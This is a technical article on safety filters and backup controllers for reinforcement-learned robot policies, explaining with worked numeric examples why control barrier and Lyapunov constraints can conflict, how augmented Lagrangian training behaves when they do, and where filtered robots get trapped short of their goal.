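# Backup controllers for learned policies whose safety and stability constraints conflict

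## Safety, stability and learned controllers

A backup controller takes over a robot, vehicle or other machine when the learned controller that normally runs it cannot both keep it safe and bring it closer to its goal. For example, a wheeled robot heading for a point on the far side of an obstacle may be required to get closer to the point and stay clear of the obstacle. On open floor, many movements obey both rules. But if the robot is already as close to the obstacle as it is allowed to be, and the obstacle is directly between it and the point, any movement that brings it closer to the point also takes it too close to the obstacle. The designer must decide what should act when no movement obeys both rules, and which rule should give way.

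Control engineers call the two rules safety and stability. Safety means the machine never enters a forbidden state. Stability, in the work described here, means it converges to its goal state. In *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) simulated a unicycle robot that drives to a destination among obstacles. They gave it a learned controller and a backup controller, and named the combination BLAC.

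### The system and the learned policy

The state x of a system is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment. For the unicycle these are two position coordinates and a heading. The action u is the list of commands that the controller can give, here a forward speed and a turning speed. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution from which the controller draws one. In BLAC the next state follows from the current one by

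xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ + d(xₜ).

The term f describes what the system does without any command, and g describes how commands act on it. The term d, which BLAC estimates from data, covers whatever the engineer's model leaves out. A system of this form is called control-affine because the action enters linearly, though the state may enter nonlinearly. In the unicycle, for example, doubling the commanded speed doubles the distance covered in a step, whatever the heading. In continuous time, the same structure is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state.

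Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor below one. Many algorithms use two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Training fits the critic to recorded transitions, so that its estimate for one step matches the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next. It then shifts the actor towards actions for which the critic's estimate is high. BLAC's actor outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the controller draws its action.

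The unicycle earns reward for moving closer to its destination and loses a little for deviating from a preset speed. The reward does not account for obstacles. An engineer could add a penalty for collisions, but this would not rule them out. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere to outweigh the penalty, or if its critic extrapolates badly. Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore usually measures violations as a separate quantity, called the cost, and sets a limit on it.

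### Limits on a trajectory and limits at every step

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. The policy must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost over a trajectory below a budget d. This constraint is trajectory-wise, so it does not restrict where along the trajectory the policy incurs the cost.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a common benchmark setting, a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step inside a hazard costs one point, a robot that cuts through the hazard for 20 steps in every episode complies. Because the budget applies to the average, a policy can also comply when some episodes go far over it. In their worked example, a policy has no violations in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under the budget, although one episode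 in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

They also measured the size of this tail for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, in nine combinations of algorithm and task. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. Only the ninth, which used an algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization, had an acceptable average that concealed a bad tail, with a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth. It also earned little reward, and the figures come from three training runs.

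A budget suits some costs well. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give the examples of wear and tear and of a robot that must finish its mission before the battery runs out. For collisions, they set the budget to zero because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero rules out a violation at any step.

A step-wise constraint requires the cost of each transition to stay below a limit, regardless of earlier transitions. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Dropping the glass violates the constraint even if the robot handled it carefully until then. BLAC's safety rule is a step-wise constraint that comes from control theory.

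### Safe sets and control barrier functions

To write "stay clear" as mathematics, an engineer picks a function h of the state that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The unicycle has one such function for each obstacle,

h(x) = ½(distance² − δ²),

where the distance runs from the obstacle to a point on or just ahead of the robot, and δ is the smallest distance allowed. The safe set consists of the states in which every such function is at least zero. A set is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set remains there. Safety, in this literature, is forward invariance of the safe set.

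The mathematician Nagumo found in the 1940s what invariance takes: wherever h equals zero, it must not be falling. That condition concerns only the boundary and gives a controller no guidance on the way there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount how later work extended it to the interior. Some versions demanded that h never fall anywhere, which is far too strict, since the robot could then never take a single step towards an obstacle. The modern version lets h fall, at a rate that shrinks as h does. A function h is a control barrier function, or CBF, if in every state concerned some permitted action achieves

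ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example a constant times h. Ames and colleagues state that the system stays in the safe set if the controller obeys the inequality in every state and varies smoothly enough with the state, and if h has a non-zero slope along the boundary. Outside the set, h is negative, so the right-hand side of the inequality is positive and h has to rise, which means that a system pushed out of the set by noise or a modelling error returns to it.

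Learned controllers act in discrete steps, and BLAC uses the discrete form of the condition,

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now),

with η between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.2 and the smallest allowed distance is 1 metre. At 3 metres from the obstacle h is 4, so after the next step it must be at least 3.2, which corresponds to 2.72 metres. The robot may approach by 28 centimetres. At 1.1 metres h is 0.105 and may fall only to 0.084, and the permitted approach is about 2 centimetres. With η at 1 the condition asks merely that the next state be safe, and with η at 0 it forbids any approach. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the same trade-off in continuous time, where a faster permitted decrease makes the constraint less restrictive and more short-sighted.

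The definition requires that some permitted action can keep the function's value from falling too fast. Distance to a wall may therefore not be a CBF for a heavy car, because at high speed the brakes may be too weak to slow that fall in time. In *NLBAC*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every policy has some chance of reaching one from there. An engineer has to choose h so that the safe set excludes these states.

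### Control Lyapunov functions and convergence

"Get closer" receives parallel treatment. A control Lyapunov function, or CLF, is a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and for which some permitted action in every state achieves

V̇(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x)),

with γ increasing and zero at zero. In discrete steps, with a constant β between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

V(next) ≤ (1 − β) V(now).

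If β is 0.1 and V starts at 10, V must be at most 9 after one step and 8.1 after two, and it must be below 1 by the 22nd. The CBF and CLF conditions look alike, but a CBF only limits how fast h may fall, whereas a CLF requires V to decrease at every step. Ames and colleagues explain that this makes a Lyapunov function a poor safety condition, because it forbids the system from leaving any smaller region around the goal once inside it, when safety requires only that the system stay in the safe set.

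BLAC learns its Lyapunov function. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou define a second cost, separate from the one for violations, as the distance between the next state and the goal. A critic network estimates the discounted sum of these distances from each state onwards, and this estimate, L, serves as V. Because the policy samples its actions at random, stability is defined by the expected distance from the goal. The goal is stable in mean cost if this expected distance tends to zero over time.

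Lyapunov stability, the usual notion of stability in control theory, requires that for every distance ε > 0 there is a starting distance such that any trajectory that begins within it stays within ε of the goal for all time. Convergence to the goal guarantees this in linear systems, but not in general. The BLAC paper cites a counterexample by Vinograd, a system in which every trajectory converges to the goal, but some that start arbitrarily close to it first move a fixed distance away. This matters for safety because a trajectory may hit an obstacle while moving away from the goal.

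Zhao and colleagues therefore require more of BLAC than convergence. L must shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, as in the discrete condition above. But their proof requires only an average decrease over the states the policy visits, so L may still rise in particular states. NLBAC, the 2025 successor, imposes the decrease in every state. In both systems L is a neural network fitted to data, so the guarantee holds only as far as the network matches the true sum.

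### Quadratic programs and safety filters

Both conditions are linear constraints on the action u when the system is control-affine and time is continuous, because ḣ and V̇ are then linear in u. A quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic cost subject to linear constraints, can therefore find a suitable action. Solvers are fast enough to solve a small QP at each control step.

The most common use is the safety filter, a layer between the policy and the machine that changes a proposed action only as far as safety requires. Ames and colleagues write it as

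minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where k(x) is the action that the policy proposes. Take a simple robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, 2 metres from an obstacle's centre, with a smallest allowed distance of 1 metre. With the h given earlier, h is 1.5, and it falls at twice the speed of approach. If α(h) equals h, the robot may approach at no more than 0.75 metres per second. A policy that proposes 1 metre per second forwards and 0.2 sideways gets 0.75 forwards, and its sideways motion passes unchanged. Had it proposed 0.5 forwards, the filter would have changed nothing.

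Such a filter is appealing largely because it can back up any policy, but it looks only one step ahead and doesn't take the task into account. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that keeps a robot arm with a learned policy from spilling a bag's contents but also keeps it from lifting the bag. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that even a controller that reliably reaches its goal on its own may, once filtered, circle endlessly or stop in the wrong place. The quadratic program (QP) also has no solution when no action meets the safety condition. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to minimize harm in such states. When pushed hard, their humanoid robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person beside it.

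A QP can take the goal into account as well. Ames and colleagues add the CLF condition as a second constraint and loosen it with a slack variable s, an added quantity that lets a constraint be broken at a price:

minimise ½uᵀHu + ps² subject to V̇(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x)) + s and ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The matrix H weights the effort of the different commands, and p sets the penalty for lost progress. Only the goal condition has slack, so the robot gives up progress rather than clearance in states where no command can satisfy both conditions. Without the slack, the program would have no solution in those states.

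## Why no action may satisfy every constraint

### Half-spaces of actions

In any one state, the CLF and CBF conditions are two linear inequalities in the action u:

a·u ≤ −γ(V) − V̇₀ and c·u ≥ −α(h) − ḣ₀.

Here V̇₀ and ḣ₀ are the rates at which V and h would change without any command. A command raises V fastest in the direction of the vector a, and raises h fastest in the direction of c. Each inequality admits a half-space of actions, which with two commands is everything on one side of a straight line. According to *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025), a controller can meet both aims only if the two half-spaces overlap in every state.

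Two half-spaces always overlap if their boundaries are not parallel. If the boundaries are parallel, the half-spaces still overlap when a and c point in opposite directions, because a command that lowers V also raises h. But when a and c point the same way, every command that brings the system closer to its goal also brings it closer to the safety limit. The half-spaces then face away from each other and may have a gap between them.

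Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026) note in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* that when commands have no upper limit, the only other problem arises when a or c is zero. The command then has no immediate effect on V or h, and the system's own motion may break the condition. The test in *Safe and Dynamically-Feasible Motion Planning using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2024) similarly checks first whether the directions are independent and, if they are not, whether the remaining terms allow a common action.

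### A robot behind a round obstacle

In one example, a controller directly sets a robot's velocity u = (u₁, u₂). A round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at the origin, and the goal is (−3, 0). The stability constraint is V̇ ≤ −V, where V is half the squared distance to the goal. The safety constraint is ḣ ≥ −h, where h = |p|² − 1 and p is the robot's position.

At p = (1.2, 0) the robot is 20 centimetres from the obstacle, which is directly between it and the goal. The goal is 4.2 metres away, so V is 8.82, and V changes at the rate 4.2u₁. The CLF condition is therefore 4.2u₁ ≤ −8.82, or

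u₁ ≤ −2.1.

The value of h is 0.44, and it changes at the rate 2.4u₁. The CBF condition is 2.4u₁ ≥ −0.44, or

u₁ ≥ −0.18.

The robot has to approach the obstacle at 2.1 metres per second or more to satisfy the CLF, and at 0.18 or less to satisfy the CBF. The sideways speed u₂ appears in neither condition, because a small sideways movement from this point barely changes the distance to the goal or the obstacle, so no velocity satisfies both conditions, however powerful the motors are.

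This state is infeasible but recoverable. The robot can satisfy the CBF by standing still, which keeps h constant, but it can't make progress at the required rate.

On the same line behind the obstacle, at a distance r from its centre, the CLF requires an approach speed of at least (r + 3)/2, and the CBF allows at most (r² − 1)/(2r). The required speed exceeds the allowed one by 1.5 + 1/(2r), so the constraints conflict along the whole line. At 10 metres from the centre, for example, the CLF requires 6.5 metres per second and the CBF allows 4.95. An engineer can shorten the stretch where they conflict by changing the rates. Doubling the CBF gain removes the conflict beyond about 3.6 metres from the centre, and a slower decay rate for V also helps.

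At the edge of the obstacle, however, tuning cannot remove the conflict. The barrier function h is zero there, so the CBF constraint rules out any motion toward the obstacle at any gain, while the CLF constraint still requires some, whatever its rate. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive a test for whether a conflict among barriers and actuator limits can be removed by a higher gain or requires a new design. Conflicts that require a new design occur where the terms that the gain multiplies are zero.

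### Actuator limits

Half a metre to the side, at (1.2, 0.5), a and c are no longer parallel. The two conditions become

4.2u₁ + 0.5u₂ ≤ −8.945 and 2.4u₁ + u₂ ≥ −0.69.

The half-planes now overlap in a wedge, and the slowest velocity in the wedge is at its corner, about (−2.87, 6.19), which is 6.8 metres per second and mostly sideways. If the robot can't exceed 3 metres per second, the state is infeasible. Yet the robot could easily satisfy either condition alone, the CLF condition by driving straight at the goal at 2.1 metres per second and the CBF condition by standing still.

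The required speed rises steeply near the line behind the obstacle. At (1.2, 0.1), it is about 32 metres per second. If the limit is 3 metres per second, every point with first coordinate 1.2 that lies within about 1.8 metres of the line is infeasible. A robot with unlimited speed would meet the conflict only on the line, and it would rarely be exactly there. The speed limit extends the conflict to a region around the line, which the robot has to cross or avoid.

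Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, warn that knowing a CLF and a CBF does not guarantee a usable action when commands have limits. There may be no permitted action that satisfies even one of the two conditions. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) includes the case in which the CBF half-space contains no permitted actions. Adding a slack variable to the CLF condition does not help in that case, because every permitted action still violates the CBF condition.

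Even if every state has an action that satisfies all the constraints, the CBF guarantee may not hold, because it also requires the action to vary smoothly with the state. Zinage and Bakolas cite a counterexample by Robinson, a quadratic program that has exactly one solution in every state, but whose solution changes more and more steeply as the state approaches a certain point.

### Several barriers

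A robot usually has more than one obstacle to avoid, and each restricts its actions to a half-space. In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), these CBF half-spaces intersect in a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and the CLF half-space must overlap it for any action to satisfy every constraint. For a robot that can stop instantly, the polytope is never empty inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies every CBF. But another obstacle may rule out all the actions that also satisfy the CLF.

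For example, if a second obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (1.2, 2.7) and the robot is back at (1.2, 0.5), the obstacle's CBF limits the upward speed u₂ to 0.87 metres per second. The earlier two conditions require an upward speed of at least 6.19 metres per second, so no velocity satisfies all three conditions, however fast the robot can move. The robot could still drive through the gap between the obstacles, which is about 95 centimetres wide, but not while V decreases at the required rate.

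Machines that can't stand still, such as aircraft, may also face barriers that conflict with each other. Mousavi and colleagues study linear systems in which several conditions depend on the same combination of commands, so each condition sets either a lower or an upper bound on a single number. A solution exists if the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound and the actuators can produce a value in between. In their aircraft example, the pilot's aids must limit roll rate, sideslip and sideways load using only the ailerons and rudder. The conditions on sideslip and load both depend on the rudder command alone, so that command has to respect four bounds. It could do so in their simulated flight, where their filter kept the load at or below 0.00771 g, under a limit of 0.008 g. A filter that ignored the load let it reach 0.00975 g.

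By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some of them, multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, yield a contradiction. In the round-obstacle example, u₁ ≤ −2.1 and −u₁ ≤ 0.18 add up to 0 ≤ −1.92.

How an engineer combines barriers can also create conflicts. Zinage and Bakolas consider a system that is allowed to be in either of two safe regions. If a program imposes the CBF conditions of both regions, the system must stay in their intersection, which is more than the task requires and may be impossible.

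### Margins for model error

The conditions so far assume that the engineer knows how the system responds to a command. If the model is uncertain, a robust controller tightens both conditions so that they hold for every response within that uncertainty. Suppose an unknown drift of up to 0.5 metres per second can push the robot at (1.2, 0) in any direction. The CLF then requires u₁ ≤ −2.6, to make progress against the worst drift, and the CBF requires u₁ ≥ 0.32, so the robot has to back away. Each limit has moved by 0.5, which widens the gap between them from 1.92 to 2.92.

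Dorsey and colleagues use margins that shrink as the controller learns. Their system contains an unknown constant, which the controller estimates while keeping a bound on the error. Both conditions include a margin proportional to this bound. Since the bound never increases, the margins are largest at the start. One of their simulations begins outside the safe set, and with their parameters h would have to rise at a rate of at least 1.16 if the model were exact. The initial margin adds 9.68 to this minimum. The actuators could still deliver the required action in that example, but the program is not guaranteed to have a solution in general, and their theorems assume that one exists.

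Leaving out the margins does not solve the problem either. In a second simulation, which began inside the safe set, a controller without margins used a wrong fixed value for the constant and left the safe set after 4.54 seconds. The version with margins stayed inside.

BLAC estimates its unknown term d with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. Zhao and colleagues use only the mean in the constraints for training the primary controller, but both in the backup controller. They stop updating the Gaussian process after a certain number of episodes because it works poorly with large amounts of data, so any error remaining then is permanent.

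### Coarse time steps

Cohen and Belta, in *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a controller that looks only one step ahead may let the system get very close to the safety limit before it intervenes, and by then the optimization program may have no solution. A digital controller also holds each action until the next step, so the action can be unsafe if the steps are too long.

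In the round-obstacle example, the CBF allows a robot at (3, 0) to approach at up to 1.33 metres per second. In continuous time, this limit would shrink as the robot came closer. But if the controller holds that speed for more than 1.5 seconds, the robot hits the obstacle, even though the action was admissible when the controller chose it.

The discrete form of the conditions has a different flaw, since it checks only the robot's position at the end of a step. With a one-second step and a speed limit of 3 metres per second, a full-speed command from (1.2, 0) straight at the obstacle puts the predicted position at (−1.8, 0), on the far side. Between those two points, h rises from 0.44 to 2.24 and V falls from 8.82 to 0.72. The command therefore satisfies the discrete CBF, and the discrete CLF for any β up to about 0.92. Its path still runs through the obstacle, so a coarse step can conceal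 an infeasible state as well as create one.

### Commands that set acceleration

Because machines have mass, their motors usually control acceleration rather than velocity. The rate of change of h then depends on the current velocity, not on the command. Such an h has relative degree two, meaning that the command first appears in its second derivative. An ordinary CBF condition constrains only the first derivative, so the controller's command cannot affect whether the condition holds at that moment.

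The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. The engineer defines ψ = ḣ + α₁h and requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, which does contain the command. The guarantee then covers only states where h and ψ are both at least zero. With α₁ = 1, a robot at (1.2, 0) satisfies ψ ≥ 0 only if its approach speed is at most 0.18 metres per second. This is the same limit as before, but it now applies to the state, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that arrives faster. At 2 metres per second, the robot would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared to stop within the remaining 20 centimetres.

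States inside the set may also have no allowed action that satisfies the constraints. Mousavi and colleagues give the example of a point moving along a line, whose acceleration u must be between −2 and 2, with the constraint that position plus velocity plus 1 stay at or above zero. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, this sum is 0.2. Without acceleration it falls at 2.8 per second, but a gain of 1 allows it to fall at only 0.2 per second, so u must be at least 2.6. The state meets all the design's safety requirements, but the actuator can't supply more than 2. To fix this, Mousavi and colleagues lowered some of the gains, which excluded such states from the set, and then calculated the smallest final gain, 7/19, that left an allowed action in every remaining state.

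Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on only two tasks. In both, the command sets a speed directly and affects h immediately, so their results provide no evidence about machines whose momentum matters.

### Feasibility now and later

Each test so far concerns a single state, but an action that satisfies every constraint now may lead to a state in which none does. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If its controller checks only whether the car can avoid hitting an obstacle in the next half second, it will find an acceptable action until the obstacle is about 4.4 metres away, which is how far the car travels in that time while braking. When the obstacle is between 4.4 and 10 metres away, the check succeeds even though a collision is inevitable.

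In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) distinguish the task's constraint, such as avoiding a collision at all times, from the one an engineer builds into the controller, which usually covers fewer steps. They call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the controller's constraint at the current step, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will always exist. The engineer can choose only the controller's constraint, and a good choice makes every initially feasible state endlessly feasible.

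They name two reasons for the loss of feasibility and illustrate both with an emergency-braking task. One is an imperfect policy. After 50 training steps, a learned policy satisfied its constraint at first but broke it one step later. At that moment the car still met the task's constraint and would meet it at the next step too, but a later violation had become inevitable. After 10,000 training steps, the policy kept the car within the constraint for the whole run.

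The other reason is a badly designed constraint. Here Yang and colleagues used model predictive control, which plans actions for a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), applies the first and then plans again. With a horizon of five steps, the controller pursued its objective for too long. It was braking as hard as it could by the fourth step, but it was already too late. A long enough horizon solved the problem.

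At (1.2, 0) in the round-obstacle example, no action satisfies both the safety and stability constraints. More training can improve an imperfect policy, but even a perfectly trained network would violate at least one constraint there.

### What training does with an infeasible constraint

BLAC doesn't solve a quadratic program for each action of its primary controller. It trains the actor so that the actions satisfy the CBF and CLF conditions. For this it draws a batch of past states from storage, lets the current policy choose an action in each, and predicts the next state with the model. It then calculates by how much each condition fails:

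rᵢ(x) = max(0, (1 − η)hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(next)) for each safety function i,

r_L(x) = max(0, L(next) − (1 − β)L(x)) for the learned Lyapunov function L.

These shortfalls are zero where the condition holds. Rᵢ and R_L are their averages over the batch. Training should make all the averages zero while maximizing the expected reward.

The augmented Lagrangian method replaces this constrained problem with a single quantity to minimise:

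−J + Σᵢ(λᵢRᵢ + ½ρᵢRᵢ²) + ζR_L + ½ρ_L R_L².

J is the critic's estimate of future reward plus a bonus for varied actions. The multipliers λᵢ and ζ act as prices for each unit of shortfall, and the coefficients ρᵢ and ρ_L penalise its square. At each update the network takes a small step that lowers the whole expression. The prices and penalties then change by

λᵢ ← λᵢ + μRᵢ, ζ ← ζ + μR_L, ρᵢ ← Cρᵢ, ρ_L ← Cρ_L,

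where μ is a small step size and C is a constant greater than 1.

The multiplier increases as long as there is a shortfall, which puts more weight on removing it as the network trains. If some policy satisfies all the conditions, the shortfall reaches zero and the multiplier stops rising. Zhao and colleagues preferred this method to the more common primal-dual update because they found it easier to tune when different networks learn at different speeds.

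If the batch contains a state like (1.2, 0), where the shortfalls can't all be zero, at least one average shortfall is positive whatever the network does, so at least one multiplier rises at every such update. No multiplier can fall, because a shortfall is never negative. The penalties ρᵢ and ρ_L grow whatever the shortfalls are, and the published algorithm sets no upper limit for them. With C at 1.01, for example, they would be about 21,000 times their initial value after 1,000 updates.

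The round-obstacle example is small enough to calculate. Take the two limits on u₁, give each a constant penalty coefficient of 1, and add a cost of ½u₁² for effort. The standard method for inequalities, which Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, analyse, finds the best u₁ in each round and then adds the remaining violation to the multipliers. Starting with both multipliers at zero, it produces these values:

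| Round | u₁ | Multiplier of the CLF limit | Multiplier of the CBF limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.76 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −1.01 | 2.42 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1.10 | 3.42 | 2.33 |
| 10 | −1.14 | 10.15 | 9.01 |
| 100 | −1.14 | 96.40 | 95.26 |

The action settles near −1.14, halfway between the limits of −2.1 and −0.18, and breaks each by 0.96. Both multipliers continue to grow by 0.96 per round, but their effects on u₁ almost cancel because one pushes it down and the other pushes it up.

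This outcome follows from general results. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the size of the violation never increases from round to round and tends to the smallest possible value, even when that value isn't zero. Andrews and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that the augmented Lagrangian method converges to solutions of the "closest feasible problem". For inequalities, these solutions have the best objective among the actions with the smallest sum of squared violations. The midpoint −1.14 is the only value of u₁ that minimises this sum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) describes the optimal multiplier of an infeasible learning problem as infinite, so a growing multiplier cannot settle at any finite value.

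Such a compromise is a poor result for a safety-critical machine. The robot approaches the obstacle at 1.14 metres per second, more than six times as fast as the CBF allows, and still fails to make the required progress. The method gives neither condition priority, and the balance between them depends on the units. If the penalties apply to the shortfalls in V̇ and ḣ instead of to the limits on u₁, the action settles near −1.63, because V̇ responds more strongly to the command than ḣ does. The robot then comes closer to satisfying the CLF but approaches the obstacle almost nine times as fast as the CBF allows. BLAC measures its shortfalls in units of h and L, and its balance may also shift during training because L is a network that changes.

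The convergence proofs apply to convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the best solution overall, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2014) shows a weaker result for a related algorithm. When the constraints have no solution, that algorithm may end at an infeasible stationary point, where a constraint is still broken but small changes no longer reduce the violation.

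Growing multipliers can also damage what the network has already learned. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that failed to satisfy one of its constraints for a long period. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented the collapse, but this only stabilises training. It can't create an action that satisfies every constraint where none exists. The paper also reports that, with all constraints imposed at once, the agent satisfied every one but failed completely at its main task until the researchers added success at the task as a further constraint.

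### Why the batch average hides the conflict

BLAC's safety rule applies to every step, but in training it becomes a condition on an average. If the average shortfall over a batch were exactly zero, every state in the batch would satisfy the rule, because shortfalls can't be negative and so can't cancel out. A small positive average is much harder to interpret.

Suppose a batch has 256 states and three of them are at (1.2, 0), where the compromise of −1.14 misses the CBF limit by 0.96. The other 253 satisfy the limit. The average shortfall is 0.011, the same as if every state missed the limit by 0.011. We therefore can't tell from the average whether the batch contains a few states where training can't succeed or may only need more training.

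The penalty for the three states is also small because BLAC squares the average shortfall instead of averaging the squared shortfalls. In this batch, the squared average is about 0.00013, whereas the average of the squares would be 0.011, about 85 times as much. All states also share one multiplier for each condition. If the three states cause it to rise, the penalty for a shortfall rises in every state, including those where the policy could satisfy the condition with a little more caution.

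The policy's randomness can also cause a shortfall, because near an obstacle some sampled actions will violate the CBF constraint even if many others would satisfy it. An engineer therefore can't conclude that the constraints conflict just because a small shortfall persists.

States where the constraints conflict may also be rare in the data. BLAC stores transitions only while the primary controller acts. If the backup controller takes over near an obstacle, BLAC does not store the states the backup visits, so later batches contain fewer examples of situations where the primary controller fails.

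## How a controller gets trapped short of its goal

When no action satisfies both constraints, a controller that gives safety enough weight avoids the obstacle but sacrifices progress toward the goal. It may then stop permanently before reaching the goal. Control engineers call the point where it stops an undesired equilibrium, or a trap, and the standstill a deadlock.

A trap breaks no safety rule, so counting violations doesn't reveal it, but it can still ruin the task. Tan and Dimarogonas's *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* gives the example of a spacecraft that avoids every collision but fails to dock because it never reaches the right orientation. Traps may also lie very close to unsafe states. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* warns that this can force designers to use very conservative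 safety margins.

### The unicycle task

Zhao and colleagues describe this failure in BLAC's unicycle task and mark several positions beside the obstacles where the robot can get stuck. The stability constraint directs the robot through an obstacle and the safety constraint keeps it out, so the robot stops.

The reward gives the robot little incentive to start a detour. It adds 30 points for each unit the robot moves closer to its destination and subtracts 0.1 times the squared deviation from the preset speed. Moving 0.1 units further away therefore loses 3 points, while driving one unit too slowly loses only 0.1. The robot would regain the 3 points later in the detour, but the critic has to predict this before it can favour the first step.

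The learned Lyapunov function L sums future distances from the goal, so it can allow a detour. If the policy already takes the robot round the obstacle and the discount factor is close to one, L falls at every step of the detour even while the distance grows. However, BLAC fits L to what its policies have done. For a policy that stops 4 metres from the goal, L tends to 400 with a discount factor of 0.99 and contains no information about a way round.

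### Where the robot stops

No simple formula gives the resting points of a neural network. A safety filter is easier to analyse, and a policy trained with a strong emphasis on safety should behave much like a filtered one. This example again uses the robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, with a round obstacle of radius 1 metre at the origin and the goal at (−3, 0). In this example, the policy always proposes a velocity k straight towards the goal, and the proposed speed in metres per second equals the robot's distance from the goal in metres.

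At the edge of the obstacle, the CBF condition forbids any velocity into it. Let n be the vector of length 1 that points directly away from the surface. If k points partly inward, the filter cancels that part and leaves

v = k − (k·n)n,

which is the part of the command that runs along the surface. At (0.8, 0.6), for example, the policy proposes (−3.8, −0.6). The filter turns this into (−1.08, 1.44), and the robot slides round the obstacle at 1.8 metres per second. At (1, 0) the policy proposes (−4, 0), which points straight into the obstacle and has no sideways part. The filter cancels all of it. The robot stops, and since its position doesn't change, neither does the command.

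Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove a general version of this for control-affine systems without actuator limits. They assume that the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from everywhere. A state x is then a trap exactly when h(x) = 0 and

f̃(x) = δ g(x)G(x)⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

Here f̃ is the motion the unfiltered controller would produce, ∇h is the direction h rises fastest, and the matrix G sets how heavily the filter penalises changes to each command. Without the factor δ, the right-hand side is the direction the filter pushes the system. A trap occurs where the unfiltered motion points in exactly the opposite direction. In the round-obstacle example, g and G are identity matrices, f̃ is (−4, 0), ∇h is (2, 0) and δ is −2.

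The position of a trap depends on neither the function h that the engineer uses to describe the safe set nor the CBF gain α. A different gain changes how fast the robot may approach the obstacle, but the robot still stops at the same place.

### When a trap attracts nearby paths

A robot will rarely arrive at exactly (1, 0), so it matters what happens to one that arrives slightly to the side. Let D be the distance from the trap to the goal. Let R be the obstacle's radius of curvature at the trap, which is the radius of the circle that fits the surface most closely there. If the robot is a small distance y to one side, the surface beneath it is tilted by an angle of about y/R. This tilt turns part of the inward command into a sideways velocity of about Dy/R, away from the trap. But the goal is now slightly to the side as well, so the command also has a part −y that points back toward the trap.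 Together they give

ẏ ≈ (D/R − 1)y.

If D is greater than R, the robot drifts away from the trap, and if D is less than R it drifts back.

For the round obstacle, D is 4 and R is 1, so the robot's distance from the line grows exponentially at a rate of 3 per second. A robot that arrives 1 millimetre off the line is 10 centimetres off it after about 1.5 seconds, and then slides around the obstacle. A round obstacle always repels the robot from the line in this way, because a goal on its far side is more than 2R from the trap. Such a trap is a saddle point, which attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others.

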